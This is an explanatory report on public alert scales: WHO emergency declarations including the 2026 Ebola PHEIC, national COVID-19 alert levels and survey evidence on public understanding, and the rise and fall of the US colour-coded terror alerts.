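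The explanation has some support beyond the dates. Suerie Moon and colleagues, who served on an independent panel on the Ebola response, suggested in *The Lancet* in 2015 that criticism over H1N1 might have made WHO reluctant to declare an emergency over Ebola. That was an inference about motives, though, and other worries are more prominent in WHO's internal documents. The Associated Press published some of these in March 2015, including a June 2014 memo in which WHO staff warned that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act and cooperate less. Officials also worried about the economic damage. WHO would have had these concerns about sovereignty and trade even if the H1N1 pandemic had never happened.

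The timing also fits the theory poorly. A fear of overreacting should have been strongest soon after 2009, but Chan declared the polio emergency within a week of the committee's meeting and was willing to act on Zika while scientists were still debating causation. The longest delay came a decade after swine flu, under a different Director-General.

Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair of the Congo Ebola committee, explained the delay in June 2019. He said its members saw nothing to gain from a PHEIC and potentially a lot to lose. They feared that other countries would close borders or stop flights, which would hurt Congo's economy and hamper the response. These concerns are sensible, but they are not among the legal criteria. The committee's formal task was to assess the disease, but it was also weighing the consequences of raising the alarm, much as volcano scientists do when they hesitate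 to raise an alert level.

Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, argue that the same fear affects governments earlier, when they decide whether to report an outbreak. They think it probably made China hesitate over COVID-19, and they point to the losses South Africa suffered after detecting the Omicron variant. If reporting leads to travel bans, governments have a reason to delay, which leaves WHO with less evidence for declaring an emergency.

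The vague legal criteria left room for hesitation, but they don't explain why people hesitated. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, written after the West African epidemic, argues that the criteria gave too little weight to a country's need for outside help compared with measures such as the current number of cases. That may have mattered in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where the epidemic quickly overwhelmed weak health systems. But the same criteria allowed quick action on H1N1. They also require only a *risk* to other countries, so they cannot have obliged the committee to refuse a declaration after Ebola had reached Uganda.

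The 2022 mpox decision looks most like a case of fear of repeating 2009, because a majority of the committee resisted the highest available alarm for a disease with few deaths. But the low severity was itself a reason for doubt. The 2009 dispute may have made officials more cautious in general, but there is much better evidence that trade and relations with governments caused the two long Ebola delays. The clearest effect of 2009 was on the influenza phases. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) describes their separation from national action as a "rollback" of WHO's authority.

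### Why states added a level at the top

With only two alert levels, a committee must either declare an emergency or announce that there isn't one. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee complained about this and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. It had decided against an emergency at that point, but reversed its decision a week later.

A panel on the West African Ebola epidemic proposed an intermediate alert in 2015, and a WHO review committee endorsed it in 2016, but WHO left it out of its later strategic plans. After COVID-19, several versions of the idea were proposed. Berman and Sharma describe a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) with three levels: a high-risk outbreak in one country, limited spread in several countries, and large clusters with local transmission in several countries. Like the upper phases of the pandemic alert scale used in 2009, these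 levels would be based on how far the disease had spread, not how severe it was.

Another review committee rejected the idea in 2021. According to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the committee reasoned that more levels would not have helped, because many governments had responded slowly even after WHO sent them warnings and declared a PHEIC. A further committee added in 2023 that WHO already posted continuing advice on its online Event Information Site. Zhang and Guo accept both arguments and add that even a full PHEIC failed to secure a fair supply of mpox vaccine, so a weaker alert would be unlikely to do better.

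These objections are reasonable but not decisive. The Event Information Site is for governments, so it cannot warn the public. An intermediate level might be useful even if it raised no money, because it would let a divided committee report real concern. In January 2020, hospitals and ministries could learn very little from a "no" about how close the decision had been.

States began negotiating amendments to the Regulations in 2022. The officials running the talks proposed an "early action alert", with non-binding advice, for events below the threshold for a PHEIC. A later draft reduced this to "enhanced action advice". The version that the World Health Assembly adopted on 1 June 2024 dropped the lower level and added one above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency, which came into force on 19 September 2025. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, and it is unclear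 how a pandemic emergency would apply to them.

A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. It must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

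These conditions fix the most obvious fault in phase 6, which was defined without regard to severity. H1N1 might well not have met the condition on health-system capacity, since most systems were coping in June 2009. That isn't certain, because "high risk" leaves the Director-General a good deal of discretion. Zhang and Guo report that states wanted this discretion and asked for a definition that would not delay a response.

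On 11 March 2020 Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the Regulations. The 2021 review committee observed that most countries substantially stepped up their response only after he did so, which Zhang and Guo take as evidence that the stronger word works. But by 11 March Italy was in lockdown and cases were rising across Europe, so many governments would have acted that month whatever WHO called it. If the word did make the difference, governments that ignored a PHEIC while waiting for a "pandemic" may now ignore one while waiting for a "pandemic emergency".

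Declaring a pandemic emergency, the new alert level, may come to trigger obligations. The Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025, and Zhang and Guo expect a pandemic emergency to activate its provisions on sharing technology and distributing medical products once the agreement takes effect. Member states have begun attaching obligations to this level after WHO spent years separating its influenza phases from national action. Unlike those phases, the new level takes some account of how much harm a disease is doing.

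### Ebola in 2026

WHO used the amended rules for the first time within eight months. On 15 May 2026 laboratories confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in the Congolese province of Ituri, and Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller from Congo. Two days later Tedros declared a PHEIC and, in the same statement, determined that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. He had consulted both governments but declared the PHEIC before convening the committee, which Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* describes as a first in WHO's history.

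The Director-General was using the older rules in a new way and did not need the new amendments to do this. Years before they took effect, WHO had described the committee's advice on whether an event was a PHEIC as meant for cases where the Director-General and the affected country disagreed, and in May 2026 the two agreed.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight confirmed cases in Congo, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, plus two confirmed cases in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. But eight of the first thirteen samples had tested positive, which suggested that many infections were going undetected. The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, and at least four health workers had died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever. There was no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an emergency based on what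 the confirmed cases implied, whereas the committee of 2018 and 2019 had waited until after more than a thousand deaths.

He also addressed the old worry about trade. WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and hinder the response.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Its advice led to temporary recommendations three days later, which show that WHO can grade a risk even though its formal alarm has no way to do so. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists the risk as "very high" for Congo, "high" for Uganda and the surrounding region, and "low" everywhere else, with different measures for each group of countries. This is close to the regional scale that reformers had wanted, though headlines focus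 on the formal alarm instead.

An early alarm did not stop the epidemic in Congo. By the committee's second meeting, on 18 August, Uganda had gone a month without a new case, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records "grave concern" about how fast the epidemic was growing in Congo. The committee again advised that this was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but none since early November. In Congo, 452 of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks were outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were still not being found in time.

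No one can know how much worse a later declaration would have made things. But Uganda succeeded and Congo failed under the same alarm, which suggests that local conditions mattered more than the alarm, and WHO named insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. This fits the 2021 review committee's view that slow action is a bigger problem than missing alert levels.

The epidemic also showed a limit of the new top level. Between May and November the death toll grew roughly seventyfold, but the alert remained a PHEIC. A disease that kills nearly half of the people with confirmed infections can remain below a pandemic emergency as long as it stays mostly in one country. The three-level PHEIC would probably not have changed level either, since the outbreak fitted "limited spread in several countries" in both months. That may be right for a scale meant to mobilise the whole world,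 but the public cannot use it to tell an outbreak of eight confirmed cases from one of twelve thousand.

On 18 November Tedros accepted the committee's advice to continue the PHEIC, and on 25 November he issued new recommendations. The recommendations, reported in Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), include faster trials of vaccines and treatments and more intensive work in the parts of Congo where transmission is rising. The committee also wanted health facilities to stop infections from unsafe injections and to shorten the delay between first symptoms and care. WHO advised other countries to identify travellers who may have been exposed, but not to interfere unnecessarily with flights.

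## Did people understand the national COVID-19 alert levels?

By 2020 WHO had stopped asking governments to follow its global phases, which covered only influenza. Many governments made their own scales for COVID-19, often within weeks. For *COVID-19 alert level systems*, Rohan, Bochner and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior officials who had worked on these scales in eight countries or states. Only one of the eight had a scale for health emergencies before COVID-19, and none formally evaluated whether its scale worked. Some of the most detailed evidence on what the public understood comes from surveys in England.

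### Danger, rules or both

| Scale | Levels | What a level stated | Public numerical thresholds at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, March 2020 | 4 | The danger and the rules | No |
| South Africa, May 2020 | 5 | The danger and the rules | No |
| United Kingdom, May 2020 | 5 | The danger | A formula, but an unusable one |
| England's local tiers, October 2020 | 3 | The rules, under a danger label | No |

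Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern introduced New Zealand's four alert levels on 21 March 2020, when the country had 88 confirmed and probable cases. According to NZHistory, she moved the country to level 2 at once. In the New Zealand Government's official summary (2020), each level paired a risk assessment with a list of measures. At level 1, "Prepare", the virus was contained at home but uncontrolled abroad, and all schools and businesses could open. Restrictions were cumulative, so level 4 included those of every lower level. The numbering was simple, but the rules behind it fill four pages in Sport NZ's *New Zealand COVID-19 Alert Levels* (2020), a copy of the official table.

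People could learn more from the level about the rules than about the danger. By 26 March New Zealand was at level 4, the top of the scale, with 283 cases. A health ministry page from that day, *COVID-19 (novel coronavirus)* (2020), described the chance of a widespread outbreak as low if people stayed vigilant. The government had moved to level 4 early to keep that chance low, so anyone who read "4 out of 4" as a measure of infection would have been badly wrong. Ministers chose a level by weighing eight factors and a set of transmission thresholds, which officials attached to Cabinet papers such as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Resurgence Second Review of Alert Levels* (2020).

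South Africa's five levels also combined danger and rules, and the government considered economic harm as well as infections when it set them. Some of the rules damaged the scale's credibility. One official told Rohan and colleagues about a regulation against open-toed shoes, which had no basis in outbreak science. The same official said social distancing was meaningless for six people living in a tin shack. People in that position could know the level and the distancing rule but still be unable to stay apart.

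### The British formula

Boris Johnson, then Britain's Prime Minister, announced the UK's five levels in a televised address on 10 May 2020. In the wording that Willshire (2020), in *How Number 10 should illustrate its Covid alert formula*, reproduces, the level would depend "primarily" on R and the number of cases. R, the reproduction number, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. That was reasonable, but about 27 million viewers also saw a graphic that turned it into a sum, according to Ahuja, in *Boris Johnson’s Covid-19 threat alert system is a parody of mathematical precision*:

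COVID alert level = *R* + number of infections

The next day, in *Calculating the UK COVID Alert Level*, the blogger telescoper (2020) added an R of about 0.8 to the 219,183 confirmed infections and got an alert level of 219,183.8, on a scale of 1 to 5. A reader commented that the level could never again go below 219,183, because a running total of infections cannot fall.

The Conversation's *Coronavirus* explains that R and the number of infections have different units, so adding them cannot produce a number from 1 to 5. Infections are a count of people. The graphic called R a "rate", which suggests a number per day, though scientists normally use R as a number without units. Even if one ignores the units, the number of infections is so large that R barely affects the total. Raising R from 0.8 to 3 would move the blogger's total only from 219,183.8 to 219,186, although an epidemic shrinks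 when R is 0.8 and triples with each round of infection when R is 3.

Multiplying R by the number of infections would have made more sense than adding them. If 10,000 people are infected, they will infect about 8,000 others when R is 0.8 and 30,000 when R is 3. The government could then have published cut-offs for each level. Prospect's *What exactly is the R number and how useful is it?* (2020) mocks the equation but defends the use of these two numbers, since they are the most relevant facts about an epidemic's spread.

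The officials who had to run the scale dropped the sum. They worked at the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body that the government modelled partly on its handling of terrorist threats. Their draft of 25 May, the Joint Biosecurity Centre's *COVID-19 Alert level change criteria* (2020), made new infections the main indicator and R a secondary one:

| Change of level | New infections per day across the UK |
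|---|---|
| Up from 2 to 3 | More than 2,000 confirmed |
| Up from 3 to 4 | More than 20,000 confirmed |
| Down from 4 to 3 | Fewer than 10,000 estimated |
| Down from 3 to 2 | Fewer than 2,000 estimated |

The drafters set a lower threshold for leaving level 4 than for entering it, so that the level would not flip back and forth when infections hovered around one number. They also wanted at least six weeks at level 4 before any reduction. But confirmed infections depend on testing, and according to the draft, Britain never reached 20,000 a day in its first wave, when tests were scarce. That wave put the country into lockdown, yet it would not have reached level 4 on the main indicator alone, though officials could have raised the level on other grounds.

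The government's epidemic modellers, SPI-M-O (2020), broadly supported the draft but found other problems. A more sensitive test could push the count over a threshold without any change in transmission. Level 2 covered both 50 and 1,800 infections a day, which might need very different responses. The modellers also asked whether the level was meant to show the risk of transmission or the burden on health services, which the draft had not settled.

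They suggested splitting level 2 into "rising 2" and "falling 2". But that same week, *COVID-19 Alert Levels and public behaviour changes* (2020), by a group of government science advisers, recommended simple steps with no subdivisions and a clear link between each level and what people should do. The advisers expected public anxiety to rise if the level went up and nobody knew how to respond. New Zealand later introduced a level 2.5. An official there told Rohan and colleagues that it caused confusion and some outrage, and the government abandoned it.

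The British draft left others to define the actions. When England needed local rules that autumn, the government created a separate scale of three tiers, which it also called alert levels. It assigned areas to tiers based on infections, their growth, the ages of the population and the capacity of local health services. Tier 1 was "medium", tier 2 "high" and tier 3 "very high". The UK as a whole was then at level 4 of 5, so someone in a tier 1 area was under the second-highest national alert and the lowest local one.

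### Knowing the number and knowing the rule

The tiers began on 14 October 2020 as an attempt to simplify a patchwork of local restrictions. *Tiered restrictions for COVID-19 in England* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2022) analysed an online survey of 1,728 people in England from 26–28 October 2020. The survey asked people which tier they lived in and whether various activities were allowed there. The table gives the share who answered correctly, with the correct answer in brackets.

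| Question | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tier do you live in? | 84% | 81% | 89% |
| Can six people from different households meet in a park? | 81% (yes) | 67% (yes) | 52% (yes) |
| Can they meet indoors? | 66% (yes) | 68% (no) | 76% (no) |
| Can you stay overnight in someone else's home? | 33% (yes) | 79% (no) | 79% (no) |
| Can you travel elsewhere in the UK for leisure? | 50% (yes) | 29% (yes) | 77% (no) |

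Most people knew their tier, but far fewer knew some of the rules. Nobody needs to know every rule, so Smith and colleagues also looked at the 602 people who had met friends or family from another household in the past week. Only 51% of them knew the rules on meeting in parks, gardens and indoors. The figure was 63% in tier 1, 34% in tier 2 and 37% in tier 3. It may be lower in the higher tiers partly because people there who knew the rules stayed at home, which would have left them out of this group.

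Smith and colleagues suggest that people understand flat bans better than rules with exceptions. The table fits that explanation, but it also fits the possibility that people who weren't sure assumed things were banned, and so were right whenever the rules were strict. In tier 1, 44% wrongly believed that they could not stay overnight with someone, and in tier 3, 38% wrongly believed that six people could not meet in a park. Two later surveys, reported in *How has the emergence of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern influenced behaviour*, also fit the second explanation. When the government brought in new rules for the Omicron variant in late 2021, about 90% of people knew that they had to wear face coverings in shops and on public transport, but most people thought several other rules were stricter than they were.

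These mistakes probably did little to spread the virus, but they led some people to give up contact they were allowed to have. They also make a high score in tier 3 weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

As with the tiers, people knew the term "self-isolate" better than the rules behind it. *Knowledge of Self-Isolation Rules in the UK* draws on 78,573 survey responses between November 2020 and February 2022. About 88% of people knew that they should self-isolate if they had symptoms, but only 63% knew the main rules for doing so. Knowledge was lower in poorer areas, and lower in England than in the rest of the UK.

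People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the tiers survey, 71% were confident that they understood the local guidance, including many who got parts of it wrong. A Belgian national survey, *The Relation between Perceived and Actual Understanding and Adherence*, found only a weak correlation between people's perceived and actual understanding of the measures. A government will therefore overestimate public understanding if it asks people whether its alert levels are clear instead of testing them.

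In the one experiment that tested this in England, shortening the official guidance made no detectable difference to how well people understood it. *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance* assigned 1,845 adults in March 2020 to read seven pages of official self-isolation guidance, a three-page version, or the three pages with pictograms. They averaged 4.27, 4.20 and 4.13 correct answers out of six, respectively. However, the trial gave everyone the guidance to read. In ordinary life many people would never open a seven-page document, and a simple alert level may help mainly by reaching them.

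Reaching everyone was also hard. In the tiers survey, 87% of white British respondents knew their tier, compared with about 70% of respondents from other ethnic groups, although much of the gap disappeared after adjustment for age, region and other differences. In New Zealand, officials admitted to ministers in March 2021 that their usual approach to communication had run into significant problems in the latest outbreak. The Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 Resurgence First Review Alert Level Settings Further Auckland Community Cases* (2021) describes plans to work more closely with local leaders and with communities that spoke other languages.

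### The day the American map changed colour

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, graded each county separately. Its older scale rated transmission as low, moderate, substantial or high. According to *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies*, CDC looked at new cases over seven days and the share of tests that came back positive, and used whichever gave the higher level. A county reached "substantial" at 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people or 8% of tests positive. From that level up, CDC advised everyone to wear masks in indoor public places.

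On 25 February 2022, CDC replaced its alert scale with the COVID-19 Community Levels, which had three steps and relied mainly on hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. That morning, 95% of counties were at one of the top two levels of the old scale, according to Kaplan (2022), in *Coronavirus Today*. By the evening, because of the new scale rather than any drop in infections, masks were optional in 63% of counties, where 72% of Americans lived. The new scale still used case counts, but its threshold was 200 per 100,000, four times the old threshold for "substantial".

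CDC had good reasons to change the measure. Vaccines and earlier infections had made severe illness less likely, so a given number of cases meant fewer people in hospital. Case counts were also getting less reliable because people were testing at home and rarely reporting the results. At the agency's briefing (CDC, 2022), director Rochelle Walensky said the aim was now to prevent severe disease and keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

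A reporter from the *San Jose Mercury News* pointed out that this didn't tell his readers what they wanted to know, which was how to avoid catching the virus. Under that morning's rules, nearly all of California would have been in masks. Walensky replied that anyone who felt safer in a mask was welcome to wear one. Britain's modellers had asked in May 2020 whether a level shows the risk of infection or the burden on hospitals. CDC had switched from the first to the second, so "low" now meant that local hospitals were coping rather than that there was little virus about. That is less useful to someone with a weak immune system who is deciding whether to go into a shop.

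The new measure also changed later than the old one, because people usually go to hospital a week or more after falling ill. The disease modeller Alyssa Bilinski said in Science News' *How to interpret the CDC's new mask guidelines* that communities might not respond to a new surge until many people were already severely ill. CDC responded that its measure had predicted severe outcomes weeks ahead when tested on earlier waves. *Evaluation of the US Definitions for Coronavirus Disease 2019 Community Risk Levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues, 2023) found that the levels changed often, especially in small and rural counties, which could make the advice harder to follow.

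Conditions were improving at the same time, which made the map harder to interpret. On the new measure, about a third of counties were at low or medium a week before the switch, and more than half were by the day of the switch. A week later, over 90% of the population lived in such counties, according to a CDC statement of 3 March. These were real improvements, but on the map they looked the same as the overnight change caused by switching measures, because in both cases large areas turned a calmer colour.

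### Did the levels change behaviour?

In the English survey, people in higher tiers were less likely to have met friends or family from another household in the past week. About 41% of people in tier 1 had done so, compared with 33% in tier 2 and 20% in tier 3. The government wanted this, but the tier itself may not have been the reason. Pubs in tier 3 had to close unless they served substantial meals, so there were fewer places to meet. Tier 3 areas also had more infections, and people may have been responding to news about local hospitals.

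Two other activities help to separate these explanations. Among people with jobs, 59% went out to work in tiers 1 and 2 and 56% did in tier 3, so a higher alert level made little difference where people had little choice. Exercise is a better test because no tier restricted it. In tier 1, 70% of people went out for exercise or recreation, compared with 68% in tier 2 and 61% in tier 3. This is roughly what one would expect if the words "very high" put people off going out, whatever the rules were. But the difference was not statistically significant by the study's own test, and local news could have had the same effect. People in tier 3 were also no more motivated to follow the rules than people in tier 1.

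Officials who ran the scales were more positive. Those Rohan and colleagues interviewed generally thought the levels helped people understand the risk and follow the measures. New Zealand's Royal Commission on the pandemic went further in 2024, calling the country's levels a "world-leading and innovative communication and policy tool" that had proved highly effective, as RNZ (2024) reported. New Zealand had unusually few deaths, but its levels came with a closed border and legally enforceable restrictions, and the same rules without numbered levels might have worked about as well.

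Trust and practical help are also plausible alternative explanations for why people complied. An official in the Philippines thought that people had become more willing to comply because the government met their basic needs during lockdown. Like the evidence for the levels, this is an official's impression, so it is no stronger. The Belgian survey found that people who understood the measures better were more likely to follow them, but the factors it measured, including understanding, together explained less than a quarter of the variation in adherence.

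Alert levels probably helped people find out which rules applied and prepare for the next set. It is much less clear that they made people more willing to obey them. To test this, a government would have had to vary the label while keeping the rules the same, or the reverse, and compare what people did.

### Why the scales ended

New Zealand designed its four alert levels to eliminate the virus, and they stopped making sense when elimination became impossible. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), from the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, describes how more transmissible variants spread in 2021 while the public grew tired of restrictions. It found that the government had not adapted its settings early enough. In December 2021 the government replaced the levels with a traffic-light system intended to limit the virus's harm rather than eliminate it. According to The Spinoff, the earlier phase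 of the inquiry found that the government never adequately communicated this change of strategy to the public.

England's first tiers lasted just over three weeks. Infections kept rising, and on 5 November 2020 the government put the whole country into a second lockdown. It brought back slightly stricter tiers on 2 December, added a fourth later that month, and replaced them with another national lockdown in January. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concluded that the tier system had been "unlikely to be effective", and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have worked. The rules attached to the top tier were too weak, and better public understanding would not have fixed that, since more than four-fifths of people already knew their tier.

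The UK's five national levels lasted much longer, partly because little depended on them. The chief medical officers suspended them in March 2023, about a year after England's last legal restrictions ended. South Africa's levels ended in April 2022, along with the national state of disaster that gave them legal force.

Singapore's government informed the public with a scale it had designed before COVID-19 for coordination between officials. The criteria did not include how well the health system was coping, and officials were reluctant to raise the level to red, the highest, because it might cause alarm. The scale stayed at orange for about two years, and the government decided in 2023 to replace it.

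In the United States, national reporting of total COVID-19 cases and deaths ended when the federal emergency declaration expired on 11 May 2023, according to CDC's archived dataset, *United States COVID-19 Community Levels by County* (2025). This removed one of the three indicators used for the county map.

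## Why did the United States abandon its colour-coded terror alerts?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal officials issued a series of broad warnings that more attacks might follow, and people complained that the warnings were too vague to use. Tom Ridge, who ran the White House's new homeland security office, promised to standardise them. On 12 March 2002 he unveiled the Homeland Security Advisory System, a public scale with five levels. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created later that year, ran the scale until April 2011 and then replaced it. In those nine years the national level was always yellow or orange.

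### Five colours, two of them never used

*Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002, Public Papers of the Presidents), the order in which President George W. Bush created the alert system, gave each colour a name and a meaning. It also listed measures for federal agencies to consider at each level, in addition to those for the levels below.

| Level | Official meaning | Examples of measures for federal agencies |
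|---|---|---|
| Green, "low" | Low risk of terrorist attacks | Train staff and rehearse plans |
| Blue, "guarded" | General risk | Check communications with command posts |
| Yellow, "elevated" | Significant risk | Watch critical locations more closely |
| Orange, "high" | High risk | Take extra precautions at public events, or cancel them |
| Red, "severe" | Severe risk | Restrict transport and close public buildings |

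The definitions were nearly circular, since "high" meant a high risk and "severe" a severe one. Blue meant "general risk", which isn't a degree of risk. Risk also covered both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely large one. Within weeks, the American Psychological Association objected to combining the two and proposed stating them separately.

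At first the Attorney General set the level, after consulting the President's homeland security adviser. In February 2003 Bush gave this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Federal agencies other than the military had to follow the scale, and their heads had to write their own measures for each level and report on them to the President every year. States, cities and companies could choose whether to follow it. The level began at yellow and then changed as follows.

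| Period | Level | Where | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | Information from a senior al-Qaeda operative, near the 9/11 anniversary |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Reported plans to attack hotels and apartment buildings |
| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
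| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange | Whole country | More intelligence reports about the holiday season |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange | Mass transit | Bombings in London |
| 10–13 August 2006 | Red | Flights from Britain | A plot uncovered in Britain |
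| 10 August 2006 to the end | Orange | All other flights, and from 13 August those from Britain too | The same plot, and possible copycats |

The whole country spent 93 days at orange, about 3% of the time the system was in use. The last of those days was in January 2004, and the national level then stayed at yellow for more than seven years. No alert level changed after 13 August 2006. DHS's page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (November 2010) still lists the country at yellow and airlines at orange.

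DHS used red only once, for three days and for flights from one country. The alert came with a ban on liquids in hand luggage, which passengers could follow without knowing the colour. In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen counted 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert" in New York's five main newspapers over those days, of which only six mentioned the colour system.

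### Nobody outside could check the level

Bush's order required officials to consider how credible the threat information was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences might be. But it set no thresholds and called for "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation". An earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described in detail what kinds of intelligence would trigger each of its alert levels.

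The designers had expected to fill in some of the gaps later. According to Shapiro and Cohen, agencies and local officials were to spend a year planning what they would do at each level, and the White House would then adjust the levels to match. But the agencies and cities had more pressing work and never wrote the plans.

Without thresholds, it was hard to tell what orange meant from one alert to the next. In February 2003 officials lowered the level from orange to yellow, citing the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. But an unnamed official told the press that the government wanted to be able to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red, the only level above orange, which would have involved closing public buildings. If that account is right, officials lowered the level so that they could raise it later. They went back to orange eighteen days after lowering it.

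That September, DHS decided that it would go to orange only with "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". It broke this rule in July 2005, when it raised the level for mass transit after the London bombings. Michael Chertoff, then Secretary, said at the time that he had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. Extra care on trains was reasonable that week, but anyone who relied on the stricter rule would have wrongly concluded that DHS had such evidence.

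The public couldn't check the intelligence either, because it was secret. DHS had a reason for secrecy that weather forecasters don't have, since terrorists can read a warning and change their plans. But people then had to take each alert on trust, and Shapiro and Cohen argue that this trust falls each time no attack follows, even if the alert prevented one. None of the orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Only the August 2004 alert had a public link to later arrests, which were in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them. By then about 40% of Americans suspected that politics played some part in changes in the alert level.

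### An alert for everywhere

A nationwide alert also gave each city or business little reason to act. If an alert implies a probability *p* of an attack somewhere, and it covers *N* equally likely targets, the chance that any one of them is hit is

*p* / *N*.

Suppose an orange alert means a 10% chance of an attack and there are 1,000 equally likely targets. Each target has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hit, so by the cost-loss rule, protection is worth buying only if it costs less than a ten-thousandth of the loss. If the alert named ten buildings instead, the chance for each would be 1 in 100. But everyone else may then relax, and the attackers may switch to an unprotected target.

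The May 2003 alert covered a very wide range of possible targets, including nuclear power plants, dams, government buildings, petrol stations, freight trains, bridges, tunnels, subways and financial institutions. DHS also suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID.

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), by the audit office of the US Congress, covers three of the orange alerts. GAO asked states and territories what DHS had told them each time. These are the numbers, out of 42, that received each type of information:

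| Information received | March 2003 | May 2003 | December 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information on threats | 35 | 34 | 37 |
| Threats to a region or industry | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Threats to a site or event | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Timing of threats | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Measures to prevent an attack | 20 | 18 | 23 |

DHS was improving, but even in December most states had no information about when or at which sites an attack might come. Sixteen of the 24 federal agencies that answered, and 15 of 40 states, had learned of at least one change in the alert level from the media before DHS told them. In May 2003 the media reported the change before DHS had decided on it.

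After national exercises in 2003 and 2005 that rehearsed a red alert, the highest level, DHS found that participants were unsure what agencies were supposed to do. One state had decided to guard its bankruptcy courts, in case the economic damage from a red alert led to foreclosures and angry farmers attacked the courts. A large city planned to evacuate people into a neighbouring state after a radioactive "dirty bomb" attack, but hadn't told that state, whose own plan for a red alert included closing highways.

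### What an orange alert cost

Federal officials declared the alerts, but states and cities paid for much of the response, mainly in police overtime. DHS later made about $325 million available to reimburse some of these costs. No reliable estimate of the total existed, although two figures circulated widely.

In March 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated that an orange alert cost cities $69.5 million a week. GAO found that only 145 of the conference's 1,185 members had answered the survey, which asked what they were "spending extra per week" without explaining what to count, and that nobody had checked their answers. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the cost to the nation at $1 billion a week. He had divided the money Congress set aside for domestic security during the Iraq war by the number of weeks the operation lasted.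 That money had been budgeted, not necessarily spent, and it covered wartime measures that an ordinary orange alert wouldn't involve.

GAO's own figures are more careful but incomplete. Sixteen of 26 federal agencies reported extra costs, which ranged from about $190 to $3.7 million a day. For most of them, the extra cost of the spring 2003 alerts was below 1% of that year's homeland security funding. Most agencies kept their security high whatever the colour, so they had little to add at orange. For the forty days of the two spring alerts, states reported local government costs ranging from $2,800 in one state to $28 million in another. These amounts came from reimbursement claims, which left out some costs, and not every state had applied.

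Some places scaled back their response to alerts that gave them nothing to act on. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert, then stayed at yellow afterwards because it had no specific information.

Americans generally knew the alert level, as people in England knew their COVID-19 tier, but they did little in response. In polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of Americans could name the current level in March 2003, while 57% thought the system gave useful information and only 9% had changed their routines. Officials often asked for no change, so the 9% isn't simply a sign of failure. During the December 2003 alert, they advised people to go ahead with their holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group that campaigned for better public warnings, asked Congress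 why a credible and serious threat called for no change in behaviour.

### Easier to raise than to lower

Alerts had no expiry date. Bush's order called for reviews "at regular intervals" but didn't say how often. When DHS ended the alert of January 2004, it failed to tell one federal agency whether Washington should stay at heightened security, and the agency paid for another week of orange-level security measures.

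In 2009 Janet Napolitano, Barack Obama's Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a task force 60 days to review the system. William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA, and Fran Townsend, formerly Bush's homeland security adviser, led the task force. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) quotes the task force's finding that at best the public was indifferent to the system, and at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence".

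According to the task force's summary, which the website Security Debrief reposted, a central weakness was that the alert level was easier to raise than to lower. The members called lowering it "institutionally difficult" but did not explain why. The most likely reason is that officials feared being blamed if an attack followed.

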